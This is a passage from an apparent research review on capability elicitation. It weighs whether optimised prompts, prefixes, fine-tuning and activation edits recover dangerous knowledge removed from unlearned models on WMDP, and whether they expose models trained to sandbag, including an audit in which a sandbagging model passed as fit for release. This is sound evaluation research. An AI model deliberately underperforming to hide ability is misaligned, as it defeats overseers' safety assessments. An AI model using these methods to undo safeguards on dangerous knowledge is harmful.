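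Even when an answer doesn't come from the prompt search, it can come from a simple word association in the model's training data. *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2022) examined whether models choose a word because it often occurs near the subject's name, whatever the question. Such a model might answer "Chicago" when asked where Barack Obama was born. Because retraining each model on altered text was too expensive, the study estimated the effect from existing data and an assumed causal diagram. It found significant effects of this association and two similar ones in the 32 models studied. A prompt that draws on such an association still meets the definition of elicitation, since the association is stored in the weights, but the answer may not show that the model knows the fact the evaluator wanted to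 test.

### Automatic prompt optimisers

Many current methods search for prompts in ordinary language. A language model reads some questions, the answers given and the right answers, then writes criticism and uses it to rewrite the instructions. Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, tested whether such an optimiser learns from the right answers. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, long since overtaken by newer models, on hard science questions, puzzles about who is lying, and arithmetic with made-up operations. The puzzles and the arithmetic each had 30 training questions and 120 test questions.

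In one condition they gave the optimiser wrong answers. If the prompts had improved scores by learning the answers, this should have removed the improvement, but they found no significant drop in the test score on any of the three tasks. They could have missed a modest drop, because a comparison of 30 runs with 30 others had only about a 79% chance of detecting even a large effect. They also let the optimiser go over the same 30 questions ten times. The training score levelled off after the first pass, and when the answers were consistently wrong, the prompts did not get the model to reproduce them.

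Melcer and colleagues think their optimiser mostly improves the format and adds general advice, such as reasoning step by step or keeping the answer short, and rarely uses anything specific to one question. *AutoPrompt*, by contrast, selects tokens directly by how probable they make the right labels, so any regularity in the labels affects which tokens it picks. An optimiser that writes advice has less opportunity to pick up such regularities, but it still can.

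One prompt for the liar puzzles did particularly well. It told the model that these puzzles always have a definite answer and that it should not accept "unknown". This is false, because some characters' honesty can't be determined, but such cases are uncommon. The instruction arose by accident when a second model, acting as critic, wrongly labelled all three characters in a puzzle as truthful. When Melcer and colleagues tested the parts of the prompt separately, this instruction had a clear effect on accuracy. They call it *prevalence hacking*, since it raises the score by ruling out the rare answer. Optimisers that had the correct answers usually produced a softer and more accurate instruction, which worked less well.

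The false instruction had the same effect as the "bishop" prompt, but the gain is better evidence of the model's ability. Each puzzle requires a verdict on three characters, so a model that stopped answering "unknown" and guessed "yes" or "no" for each would get one puzzle in eight right at best. Doing better requires reasoning, so the instruction probably got the model to keep working on puzzles it would otherwise have abandoned.

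Other recent work does report overfitting. *TextReg* (2026) reports that optimised prompts tend to grow longer as the optimiser adds rules that fit only a few training examples, and then generalise poorly. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) finds that a prompt optimised on one benchmark often loses its advantage on another benchmark or with another model. *p1* (2026) concludes from earlier work that optimised prompts can capture either general behaviour or narrow patterns. These findings are compatible with the results of Melcer and colleagues, who tested on new questions of the same kind as the training questions. The ban on "unknown" raises the score on such questions, but it would lower the score on a set of puzzles where "unknown" was usually right.

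*Optimization before Evaluation* (2026) argues that testing models with unoptimised prompts can be misleading, as Jiang and colleagues argued earlier for BERT. But it also describes a model that scored 97.4% on a set of science questions with a simple prompt and a few examples. Optimisation lowered that score, apparently because it added an instruction about the answer format that confused the model. Plain prompts should therefore be included when the best score across prompts is used as a lower bound on a model's capability.

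### Nonsense that raises accuracy

Nonsense prompts can still improve the scores of models much larger than BERT. Wang, Hu and Bing (2025), in *Evolving Prompts In-Context*, produced such prompts by deleting words from sensible ones. InstructGPT, an older model, scored 81.5% on a set of arithmetic problems with a well-known instruction to work through a problem step by step. It scored 86.7% after they deleted "this", "to", "be", "have" and "the" from the instruction.

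The search could only delete words from a 15-word sentence, so there were at most $2^{15}$ possible prompts, and the choice among them could carry at most 15 bits of information. A free choice of any 20 tokens could carry about 299 bits. The answers are also numbers rather than labels, so the prompt could not have raised the score by favouring a common label. The gain therefore probably came from the model's own skill at arithmetic.

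Another of their results is harder to credit to the model. Deleting words also helped in classification tasks where random words stood for the classes, even when accuracy had started at chance. The model could not have known in advance which word stood for which class, so it must have learned this from the labelled examples in the prompt, with help from a search that used further labelled examples. The ability to tell the classes apart may still have been the model's own.

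Some helpful strings have no content. In *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains*, Shi, Wan and colleagues (2025) put long rows of punctuation, such as slashes, before mathematics questions. All six models they tested improved, mostly by small amounts. Qwen-2.5-32B went from 81.3% to 81.7% on one set of problems and from 17.6% to 22.8% on problems from a 2024 competition. The second gain is only one or two of the competition's 30 problems, though the figures are averages over five runs.

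Shi and colleagues attribute the effect to the same kind of change that Petrov and colleagues derived for a prefix, in which the extra tokens shrink a layer's output slightly and add nearly the same vector at every position. They got similar improvements by altering the activations directly, without adding any tokens. A row of slashes can't contain the answer to a mathematics problem, so the knowledge must come from the model. But the gain depends on the type, number and position of the tokens, so an evaluator who chose these by their test scores would still overestimate it.

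Meaningless tokens can also sharply lower a model's accuracy. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tested how 17 kinds of filler affect four-digit multiplication in Qwen3-235B, a large open model. Given ten worked examples, the model scored 90.6% without filler. Fibonacci numbers raised the score by 1.5 points, while lists of animals, fruits or colours lowered it to almost zero. The model could clearly still multiply, so a collapse under an irrelevant string isn't evidence that a model lacks an ability.

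A string that looks meaningless to people may still mean something to a model. Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, found that optimised prompts consist mainly of punctuation and of nouns that are relatively rare in the training data, and that a small subset of a model's activations is enough to tell them apart from ordinary text. *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (2025) used a search to turn readable passages into unreadable strings, then asked models ordinary questions about them. The models kept 82.0% of their original accuracy on a set of questions about invented contexts and 61.6% on simple arithmetic problems. The strings still held enough of the content for the models to use, so an evaluator can't rule out leakage just because a suffix looks meaningless.

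## Does a recovered score show that an unlearned model still had the knowledge?

The experiments with randomised BERT models showed that a prompt search can exploit regularities in a test even when the model has no knowledge. The same doubt applies to unlearned models, and the stakes are higher because a developer may release a model on the grounds that its dangerous knowledge is gone. An evaluator may then find a string that raises the test score again. The unlearning failed if the string elicited knowledge, but it may have worked if the string forced the answers.

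The model very probably still had the knowledge in the best-studied case, a small model unlearned with a method called RMU. But the strongest evidence for this comes from experiments that used no test answers, and the result with an optimised prefix would leave a good deal of doubt on its own.

### A proxy for dangerous knowledge

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the usual test for this kind of unlearning. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) consists of four-option multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, and cost more than $200,000 to develop. Because publishing hazardous facts would help attackers, the questions instead cover knowledge that leads up to those facts, is close to them or forms part of them. The biology section, WMDP-Bio, has 1,273 questions.

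Li and colleagues argue that a model with a high score isn't necessarily dangerous, because it may be unable to combine the facts into a working plan. They also argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge it would need to help with misuse. This second inference is reasonable for an ordinary model but much weaker for an unlearned one, because its developer has trained it in a way that lowers the score, and such training can do that without removing the knowledge.

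Unlearning usually needs two collections of text, a forget set on the unwanted subject and a retain set on subjects the model should keep. RMU retrains a few early layers. With $h_\theta(t)$ for the activations of the retrained model at token $t$ and $h_0(t)$ for those of the original model, it minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\,\lVert h_\theta(t) - c\,u \rVert^2 \;+\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\,\lVert h_\theta(t) - h_0(t) \rVert^2$$

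where $u$ is a fixed noise vector, $c$ sets its size, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the retain set. On the unwanted subject, the activations move towards noise, and on everything else they stay close to the original.

Łucki and colleagues found that in a model unlearned with RMU, a word connected with the unlearned subject distorts the activations of all later tokens, and the model soon writes gibberish. Harmless questions can trigger this too. When they asked the model how to protect oneself from bacteria, it began with sensible advice about washing hands and then broke down. RMU leaves the later layers unchanged, and its objective doesn't directly require them to lose what they store.

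### Six training questions

Łucki and colleagues tested three versions of Zephyr-7B, a small open chat model. The first was the public RMU version. They made the second with NPO (negative preference optimisation), which makes a model less likely to give the right answers to questions on the forget set. They trained the third, a comparison model, with DPO, an ordinary safety-training method, to prefer a refusal to the right answer. They scored all three by the probabilities each model assigned to the answer options. The original Zephyr-7B gets 64.4% on WMDP-Bio.

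| WMDP-Bio score | RMU | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain questions | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Universal prefix | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Fine-tuning on ten samples of general biology | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |
| Removing one direction per layer | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| Deleting 1–2% of the weights | 54.0% | 40.4% | 50.4% |

Earlier researchers had reported that greedy coordinate gradient search did not work against RMU. The search usually targets an agreeable opening, but Łucki and colleagues found that the model still produced gibberish even when given part of a correct reply. They instead optimized a prefix to make the unlearned model's activations resemble the original model's on the same text, and to make the original model's reply more probable. They used a prefix because it comes before the question and can keep the question from triggering the gibberish, whereas a suffix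 comes too late.

The loss did not include the answer key, but some of the key still influenced the search because the researchers used six WMDP questions that the original model answered correctly and the unlearned model did not. The original model's replies to those six should match the correct answers. Taking a target from a model that knows the answers risks leaking them, though here the leak is limited to six questions.

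Memorising the answers to the questions used in the search would add at most half a percentage point. RMU's gain of 24 points corresponds to about 306 more right answers, so at least 300 must come from questions that the search never used. The search could not have memorised the answers to those questions because it had no access to them. The prefixes were long enough for memorisation, since by the formula for random answer sheets, a score of 53.9% on 1,273 questions takes about 350 bits, and they could hold roughly four times as much.

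A push towards one letter doesn't explain the score either, because no letter is correct on close to 54% of the questions. Choosing the best prefix doesn't explain much, because Łucki and colleagues analysed 24 prefixes for RMU, and the best of 24 random answer sheets on a test of this size would score about 27%.

The remaining alternative explanation is that the models used shortcuts. With its prefix, NPO scored 46% on WMDP-Bio, exactly what the longest-option rule earns. RMU and DPO did better than that, but a model can combine several shortcuts. *Deep Ignorance* reports that three larger models scored 50.1%, 51.4% and 54.7% when they saw only the options, with the highest score coming from Llama 3.3 70B. So a model can slightly exceed RMU's recovered score without seeing the questions. It would be surprising if a prefix enabled a model with a tenth as many parameters to do the same, especially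 since the larger models may have used biological knowledge to infer the missing questions, but the recovered score alone does not rule this out.

If the prefix made the model better at guessing from the options, its score on MMLU, a general test, should have risen as well, but Łucki and colleagues reported no MMLU score for the prefixes. They also gave no score for the original model with the same prefix, so we don't know how much the prefix helps a model that has nothing to recover.

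A high score based on option probabilities doesn't show that a user could get the information out in words. Some prefixes got the RMU model to converse normally about WMDP questions, but its answers were often wrong and overconfident. Across the 24 prefixes, more coherent text went with a higher score only up to about 40%, and the highest-scoring prefixes did not always restore readable text. An evaluator who checked whether the model seemed to answer would therefore have picked different prefixes from one who used option probabilities.

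The input format also affected the result. Some strings worked only with the markers that separate turns in a chat, and others only without them. One raised the score to 51.4% with the markers but only to 31.2% without them. An evaluator who tested it only without the markers would have found almost no recovery.

### What an ignorant model scores

To judge a recovered score, we need to know what a model without the knowledge would score. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance*, trained on data without documents about dangerous biology, give a more realistic figure than blind guessing. They had no suppressed knowledge to recover, except what they learned from documents the filter missed. The stronger filter removed about 8% of the documents used in the main stage of training. The filtered models have 6.9 billion parameters, and *Deep Ignorance* includes an unfiltered model of the same size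 for comparison.

The researchers also made the test harder to game by removing the 405 questions that all three larger models had answered correctly from the options alone, which left 868.

| Training data | All 1,273 questions | 405 shortcut questions | 868 remaining questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Weaker filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |
| Stronger filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |

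On the full test, the filtered models score about 40% without any attack, which is more than halfway from guessing to the unfiltered model's score. So only 12 or 13 points separate the unfiltered model, which has the knowledge, from the filtered models, which lack it.

The three unlearned Zephyr models score between 28% and 30% on plain questions, about ten points below these ignorant models. They seem to have lost the ability to use general biology and test-taking shortcuts on this subject, as well as any dangerous knowledge. A prefix that restored only those general abilities would raise their scores to around 40%. That would leave about 14 points of the gain to explain for RMU, 9 for DPO and 6 for NPO, instead of 24, 21 and 16.5.

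The true figures could be even smaller. Zephyr is the stronger model, with 58% on MMLU compared with 46% for the unfiltered model in *Deep Ignorance*, so an ignorant version of Zephyr would probably score more than 40%, but no such version exists. An ideal comparison would also give the ignorant model a prefix from the same kind of search. *Deep Ignorance* reports universal suffix attacks on the filtered models and describes the models as robust to them, but a different search produced those suffixes.

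The 868 remaining questions are a fairer test, but the filtered models still score about nine points above chance on them, whether from general biology, remaining shortcuts or documents that got past the filter. The unfiltered model beats the filtered ones by 17 to 24 points on the shortcut questions, a larger margin than on the others, so many of the shortcut questions also measure what a model learned from the documents the filter removed. Excluding them makes a high score harder to explain by shortcuts, but it also makes knowledgeable models look less knowledgeable.

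The filtered models score no better than chance in the cloze format. This is the clearest separation, but the format is hard for all models. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scores 72.4% on the full test, 64.6% on the 868 questions and 46.3% in the cloze format. Łucki and colleagues used only lettered options, so we don't know whether their gains would hold in the cloze format.

An experiment in *Deep Ignorance* shows how easily a score can rise for reasons other than knowledge. The researchers had a language model rewrite biology papers to contain false information, then trained filtered models on them. They expected this to lower the scores, but it often raised them. If the rewriting worked as intended, the models couldn't have learned the correct facts from these papers. The researchers suspect that training on biology-related text made the models better at exploiting heuristics in the test.

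### Recovery without the answers

The other methods in the Zephyr experiments are more informative than the prefix, because it is harder to see how they could have come to contain the right answers.

Fine-tuning on ten samples from the retain set, which covers general biology and excludes the forget set, raised the RMU model's score from 29.9% to 61.6%. The samples were plain scientific text with no multiple-choice questions, and ten such passages can't teach a model the answers to some 400 questions on another part of the subject. The results for NPO and DPO are slightly weaker evidence, because Łucki and colleagues turned those models' samples into multiple-choice questions with right answers, so practice with the format could account for some of the gain.

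*Deep Ignorance* includes two experiments that serve as controls for this explanation. In the first, the researchers trained a filtered model on almost 99,000 multiple-choice questions, after removing any that touched on the blocked subject. Its score on the 868 questions rose by only two points, as did the unfiltered model's. In the second, they fine-tuned models at length on Wikipedia text, which has little to do with biology. The filtered models' scores did not improve, but models treated with circuit breaking, another method that scrambles activations on an unwanted subject, quickly regained theirs. We should expect this pattern if fine-tuning elicits existing knowledge, since only the circuit-broken models had any to recover.

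Removing a direction from the activations gives equally strong evidence for RMU. At each layer, Łucki and colleagues averaged the difference in activations between the original and unlearned models over many questions about the forget set. They scaled this difference to a unit vector $r$ and subtracted its component from every activation:

$$h' = h - (h^\top r)\,r$$

The model applies the same $r$ to every question, and calculating $r$ requires no answer key. The RMU model's score rose to 64.7%, level with the original model's 64.4%, while its MMLU score barely changed, from 57.1% to 57.3%. If the operation had only made the model better at guessing from the options, its MMLU score should have risen too. Some of the information in $r$ came from the original model, but when the researchers estimated $r$ from the unlearned model alone, the RMU model still scored between 52% and 55%.

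Deleting weights raised all three scores by at least ten points, and a deletion can hardly add facts to a model. However, the researchers used the forget set to choose which weights to delete, so the method used some information about the subject.

For RMU, three quite different operations restored most or all of the lost score, and the prefix result is consistent with the same explanation. The evidence that NPO left the knowledge in place is weaker. Its score never exceeded 52.7% in the table, and removing directions also lowered its MMLU score by about six points. Łucki and colleagues see signs that NPO may remove knowledge more deeply. NPO may also have damaged the model more broadly, since it had already lowered MMLU from 58.1% to 52.1% before any attack.

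### Attacks on vectors

An *embedding attack* optimises the vectors that represent the input tokens, much as OptiPrompt did with BERT. Schwinn and colleagues applied this attack to unlearned models in 2024. Other attacks adjust activations in later layers.

Critics can object that such vectors can produce almost any output, so a success is weak evidence about the model. In the models from *Deep Ignorance*, one free vector has 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, or about 65,000 bits, compared with roughly 15 for a token. The answer key to WMDP-Bio takes about 2,500 bits, so a single free vector could hold it some 25 times over. If an evaluator optimises vectors on the same questions used for the score, the result is almost no evidence that the model still had the knowledge.

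The criticism is weaker when one set of vectors has to work on held-out questions, but shortcuts can still raise the score. In *Deep Ignorance*, the universal attack on activations raised the filtered models' scores on questions with lettered options, even though those models had little or nothing to recover. The attack used only 32 questions, none of them in the scored set.

*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) makes all its attacks universal and argues that a success can therefore be credited to elicitation rather than "answer-forcing". The result with filtered models shows that universality alone does not justify that conclusion.

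### Searches that find nothing

Che and colleagues compared eight unlearning methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using five attacks that change only the input and six that tamper with the model's activations or weights. For five of the eight methods, the best input attack raised the WMDP-Bio score by only one or two points. The score rose more for the RMU model, from 26% to 34%, and for the model treated with ELM, which trains a model to respond like someone without expertise, from 24% to 38%.

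The best input attack on the untouched model raised its score from 70% to 75%. That model had no unlearned knowledge to recover, so its five-point gain must come from a better prompt or a shortcut. Some of RMU's eight-point gain may have the same source.

The best tampering attack raised the scores of seven of the eight versions to between 57% and 71%. An evaluator who had tried only prompts might have missed this and concluded that most of these methods worked. Much of the increase came from short fine-tuning runs, some of them on papers about the unwanted subject, which could have taught the models something. But a single training step on 64 excerpts from general biology papers raised the score by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. That is far too little training to teach the answers to over 300 questions.

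The exception was TAR, a method designed to withstand fine-tuning, which never got above 36%. However, the TAR model could hardly write fluent text and scored 0.12 out of 1 for conversation, compared with 0.78 for the original model. Its resistance may mean only that little of the model still worked.

Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026), in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, built this kind of check into an extended benchmark, WMDP++. It reports the highest score that any of several jailbreak attacks achieves, and adds 100 safe questions on neighbouring topics, to detect damage to knowledge that the model should have kept. These are the biology results for Llama-3-8B:

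| Unlearning method | Plain WMDP-Bio | Highest under attack | MMLU | Safe neighbouring questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.1% | not reported | 60.1% | 100% |
| RMU | 25.0% | 28.1% | 40.2% | 26% |
| ELM | 33.2% | 49.1% | 53.9% | 48% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 54.2% | 49.0% | 36% |
| simNPO | 26.1% | 60.1% | 37.1% | 29% |
| OrthoGrad | 27.4% | 62.5% | 53.8% | 38% |

RMU and simNPO, a simplified form of NPO, score almost the same without an attack, but under attack simNPO rises to 60.1% and RMU only to 28.1%. The high scores are good evidence of retained knowledge because they are well above the 46% from choosing the longest option and the filtered models' roughly 40%. They also exceed the 54.7% that a far larger model achieved when it saw only the answer options.

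The highest scores mostly came from optimised prefixes, which Diamant and colleagues produced with the published code from the Zephyr experiments. They trained the prefixes on six questions from the same set they later scored. This overlap adds at most half a point, but it would matter with a larger training set or a smaller test, and leaving the training questions out of the score has no drawback.

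Taking the maximum over several attacks also biases scores upward. The effect is small on a test of this size, since the best of three random answer sheets would score about 26%. The maximum also leaves out some of the benchmark's own results, which is a more serious problem. The simNPO version of Zephyr scores 45.6% on plain questions but 41.4% in the column for the highest score under attack, so its supposed worst case is lower than its score without an attack.

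Another omission concerns the ELM version of Zephyr, which scores 26.6% on plain questions and at most 54.1% under the jailbreak attacks. It reached 55.8% without any search when Diamant and colleagues put solved questions from school and college biology before each test question. Solved questions from WMDP-Bio itself helped much less, giving 39.7%. If the examples had helped by leaking answers, those closest to the test should have helped most, so the gain looks like elicitation.

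### Clues from the prompt writer

Diamant and colleagues also tried PAIR, a method in which one language model writes a prompt, the target model responds, a judge scores the attempt and the first model revises the prompt. They had to drop it because the first model sometimes gave away the answer. An additional check caught prompts that stated the answer in the introduction to the question, but they found no reliable way to exclude prompts that gave indirect clues, such as an opening remark describing the process the question was about. The target model then only had to match the remark to an option.

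When the model that writes the prompt includes clues to the answer, the knowledge in the answer comes from that model. A target model that lacks the knowledge could therefore improve as much as one that has it but didn't show it before. The clues also read like ordinary scene-setting, so a person checking the prompts might miss them, particularly without expertise in the subject.

Che and colleagues kept a modified version of PAIR in which the model that writes the suffixes had to produce one suffix for all questions, which leaves little room for clues to individual answers. Its feedback was the target model's accuracy on the training questions. Another search method builds a string from tokens to which the target model assigns high probability. As a similar precaution, they placed this string between the question and the options, so that the search could not copy anything from the options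 into it.

### When a low score survives the attacks

The 28.1% for RMU on Llama-3-8B is only slightly above chance, and none of the attacks made much difference. This looks like successful unlearning, but there are two reasons to doubt it.

A recovered score depends partly on the strength of the search. Diamant and colleagues attacked the same public RMU version of Zephyr that Łucki and colleagues had raised to 53.9%, using the same published code, but reached only 36.4%. The gap may not be surprising, since the search is random and the two groups' settings and training questions may have differed. But it makes a failed attack on another model weak evidence that the knowledge is gone, especially as Diamant and colleagues did not test fine-tuning, which had worked so well on RMU before.

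The other is damage. The RMU version of Llama-3-8B lost 20 points on MMLU and fell from 100% to 26% on the safe neighbouring questions. The damage is worse in cybersecurity, where the model's plain score and its highest score under attack are both 26.57%, its MMLU score is 23%, and it gets exactly 25% of the neighbouring questions right. A model that gives the same letter every time would get scores like these. No prompt attack will raise such a model's score unless it first gets the model to choose between the options again.

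The neighbouring questions can't show whether knowledge is gone either. GPT-5.2 wrote them to a professional standard, yet the small Llama-3-8B answers all 100 biology questions correctly, although it gets only 75% on school and college biology. The questions may be easier than they look, or their options may give the answers away. A drop in score on them can also be as superficial as a drop on WMDP. The ELM version of Zephyr scored 28% on these questions, but 93% after it was given some solved examples of the same kind. The RMU version of Llama-3-8B stayed at 25% with the same help, which could mean the knowledge is gone or the model can no longer answer multiple-choice questions on biology at all.

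## Does a recovered score show that a sandbagging model was hiding ability?

Researchers studying sandbagging can build a model that underperforms on purpose and measure what it hides. This makes its recovered score easier to interpret than that of an unlearned model, because nobody can look up how much an unlearned model still knows, and researchers have to argue about what an ignorant model would have scored. In a talk on these deliberately restricted models, *Stress-testing capability elicitation with password-locked models*, Krasheninnikov (2024) calls them a test-bed for abilities that are definitely present. If a model scores 60% with its restriction lifted and 30% with it in place, an elicitation method that brings the restricted model to 58% has closed most of the gap, and one that leaves it at 31% has failed.

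The known score shows whether the ability exists, but not where a gain came from. A suffix that makes a model choose the longest option can raise the score whether or not the model knows the answers.

### Password-locked models

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, built such models by fine-tuning. They trained a capable model on questions with and without a password. With the password, the model learned to imitate the answers of a strong model, $\pi^{\text{strong}}$, and without it those of a much weaker one, $\pi^{\text{weak}}$:

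$$D_{\text{lock}} = \{(x,\; \pi^{\text{weak}}(x))\} \,\cup\, \{(\text{pwd} + x + \text{pwd},\; \pi^{\text{strong}}(x))\}$$

Each pair consisted of a prompt and the answer to imitate. Four-fifths of the weak examples contained a wrong password, such as a chess opening, a random identifier or a piece of web text, so the model also learned to ignore irrelevant strings. The main tasks were programming, competition mathematics, explaining mistakes in code, and MMLU.

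Greenblatt and colleagues count a model as having an ability if it shows that ability under some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that does not effectively supply the ability. Asking a model to translate French words like a professional translator is reasonable, but giving it a French–English dictionary is not. An optimised suffix is hard to classify this way because a person usually can't read it to see whether it works more like the instruction or the dictionary.

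Fine-tuning easily recovered the hidden performance. On tasks with long answers, one good demonstration was often enough to recover most of it. MMLU took a few hundred, probably because each multiple-choice answer provides only a few bits of information, as Roger and Greenblatt explain in a post about the study. Demonstrations from one area of mathematics also recovered performance in the others. When the researchers had no good demonstrations but could check answers, reinforcement learning often worked too, unless the model's visible performance was so poor that it almost never produced a good answer to reward.

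One demonstration can hardly teach a model to program, so most of these gains must come from elicitation. The researchers could have measured how much the training taught by giving the same demonstrations to the weak model that the locked one imitates, but they did not do this in any run. They did fine-tune the weak model before building the lock, but only to imitate the strong model so that it would attempt the tasks at all. Giving both models the same demonstrations would still have been an imperfect comparison, because the weak model was usually much smaller and might have learned less from them.

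The nearest control trained the locked model on the weak model's answers. These answers were no better than what the locked model already produced, yet its score rose slightly on two of the four tasks. The effect was small compared with the gains from good demonstrations, and it was strongest when training lasted four times as long. Some of the recovery therefore doesn't require right answers, perhaps because any further training can weaken the lock.

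### Gains in models with nothing to hide

Taylor and colleagues came closer to the missing comparison. In their auditing game, one team prepared five models and another had to find the two that sandbagged, both versions of Llama-3.3-70B that imitated the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. The second team also had a reference copy of Llama-3.1-8B that was not sandbagging. Training this copy on a single demonstration still raised its score on part of a reasoning benchmark by 10 percentage points.

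A gain can also exceed the amount the model was hiding. One of the two sandbagging models, Oak, underperformed only on computer-security puzzles that it had to solve with software tools. The password raised its score by 13 points, but training on one demonstration raised it by about 35. Ending the sandbagging can explain only 13 of those points. The demonstration may also have taught Oak something about using the tools, or brought out ability that the password did not.

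The clearest false gain came from noughts and crosses. The computer opponent always played the same way, so a model could win every game by copying the moves in its one demonstration. Most models, including honest ones, rose to nearly 100%.

Prompts were no more reliable. The second team tried worked examples and sixteen other instructions, some of which, such as Bible verses, should not have helped an honest model. Many of these prompts raised honest models' scores at least as much as sandbagging models' scores. Relying largely on these results, the team misjudged four of the five models. The only model it declared fit for release, Cedar, was sandbagging. A gain from an irrelevant string is therefore poor evidence of sandbagging, even when the gain is real.

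### Circuit-broken models

In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter and colleagues built a second kind of model that is harder to unlock. They first made a password-locked model that gives wrong answers without the password, then applied circuit breaking so that a missing password changes the model's internal activity as well as its output.

On multiple-choice questions from WMDP, prompting recovered the hidden ability of both kinds of model, either with worked examples or with *prefilling*, which means beginning the model's reply with a phrase that commits it to answering. Circuit-broken models were somewhat harder to unlock, and combinations of methods worked best. Steering vectors failed on both kinds of model. On programming problems, only fine-tuning recovered the ability of the circuit-broken models. One version that worked trained them to stop refusing harmful requests, but it later failed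 on the models of Taylor and colleagues.

Steering may have failed because of the particular method used, rather than because changing activations doesn't work in general. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) describes locks in three models with 7–8 billion parameters, where early layers write an intention to sandbag along one direction in the activations and a later layer reads it before the answer is determined. In the cases where this account predicted it was possible, interventions based on the account recovered the locked ability without changing the weights.

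*Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods on four of Hofstätter and colleagues' models. All four were made from either the base or the instruction-tuned version of Mistral.

| Method | Locked, base | Locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
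| Prefilling | 57.0% | 50.3% | 60.8% | 25.4% |
| Five worked examples | 57.8% | 51.4% | 26.8% | 28.1% |
| Noise in the weights | 15.6% | 15.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 28.2% | 17.8% | 58.4% | 29.4% |

Prefilling raised one circuit-broken model to 60.8% but left the other at 25.4%, about chance. Fine-tuning did badly on the ordinary locked models, in contrast to the results of Greenblatt and colleagues. This may be because Niyigaba and colleagues used too few demonstrations. They used only four in their main experiments, while MMLU had needed hundreds.

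### Choosing a letter and writing a program

The prompts recovered scores on multiple-choice questions but not on programming problems, possibly because they forced the model to choose a letter. A model with no knowledge can score 25% or more on a four-option test by guessing and using shortcuts. It scores close to 0% on programming problems, where a program must produce the right output on a series of test cases. A recovered programming score is therefore much stronger evidence of ability, unless the prompt contained the solution.

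But the contrast doesn't show that the answer letters were forced. These models' results with the password show that they know many of the answers, and neither an opening phrase for the reply nor a few worked examples from other questions contains the test's answers.

A simpler explanation is that programs are longer than single-letter answers. The model has to escape the lock for only one token to give a letter, while a program may need hundreds of correct tokens. If the lock has a 1% chance of taking hold again at each token, a one-token answer escapes it 99% of the time, but a 200-token program does so only 13% of the time ($0.99^{200} \approx 0.13$). Circuit breaking should make this worse, because it disturbs the activity that every later token depends on.

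The same prompt can thus elicit enough knowledge for a model to pick the correct letter on a multiple-choice question, but not enough for it to produce anything a user could run. Evaluators worried about misuse should care about whether the output is usable, though they can still learn a lot from the multiple-choice result about whether the knowledge remains in the weights.

### Controls with random attention heads

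Niyigaba and colleagues also proposed their own method and checked it unusually carefully. Each attention layer contains several heads, which work independently. The researchers measured how strongly the heads' outputs varied together across 400 questions, once with an honest prompt and once with a prompt telling the model to underperform. Using only the honest-prompt results, they grouped heads whose outputs tended to vary together, and they kept the same groups when comparing the two prompts. Then, at the last token before the answer, they switched off the heads that had lost the most connections within their group when the model underperformed.

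A control experiment tested whether switching off any attention heads would help, by comparing the chosen heads with three kinds of random set: heads from anywhere in the model, the same number of heads from each layer, and heads with similar numbers of connections. There were 20 sets of each kind. Switching off the chosen heads recovered more of the score than the average for each kind of random set, in all 16 combinations of model and grouping method. When told to underperform on MMLU, Mistral-24B scored about 24% with no heads switched off, 22% with random heads off and 53% with the chosen heads off. For Qwen3-32B, the scores were 27%, 27% and 65%.

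They also tested the models under the honest prompt, where scores fell by at most 1.25 points. If the method had worked only by making the models' choices random, these scores would have fallen towards 25%.

A stronger version of the method uses four solved questions to train small adjustments to the chosen heads. It raised Mistral-24B to 71%, but the same training on random heads gave 55%. About 31 of the 47 points gained therefore did not depend on finding the right heads. Without the random control, readers could easily have credited the whole gain to the researchers' theory of where sandbagging happens.

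The table compares several methods on MMLU for models that a prompt told to underperform. These models had no trained lock.

| Method | Mistral-24B | Qwen3-32B | GPT-OSS-20B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3% | 27.3% | 47.3% | 16.5% |
| Prefilling | 30.8% | 67.8% | 42.3% | 27.8% |
| Five worked examples | 15.6% | 73.0% | 51.3% | 20.0% |
| Noise in the weights | 33.0% | 56.5% | 45.9% | 40.7% |
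| Trained adjustments to chosen heads | 71.4% | 70.3% | 63.7% | 76.8% |

Prefilling, or starting the reply for the model, raised Qwen3-32B's score by 40.5 points, to 67.75%, and lowered GPT-OSS-20B's by 5 points. An evaluator who tried only prefilling would have found Qwen3-32B's hidden ability but missed most of the other three models'. All four models could do much better, as the last row shows, so a failed prompt is weak evidence that a model isn't hiding ability.

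### Scores below chance

Some of these models start below 25%, where the usual reading of a score no longer works. On a test with $n$ four-option questions, a model that guesses gets 25% on average, with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25 \times 0.75}{n}}$$

or about 2.2 percentage points for 400 questions. Llama-3.3-70B, told to underperform, scored 6.5% on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. On 400 questions, that would be more than eight standard deviations below chance. To do so badly, a model has to use information about which option is right.

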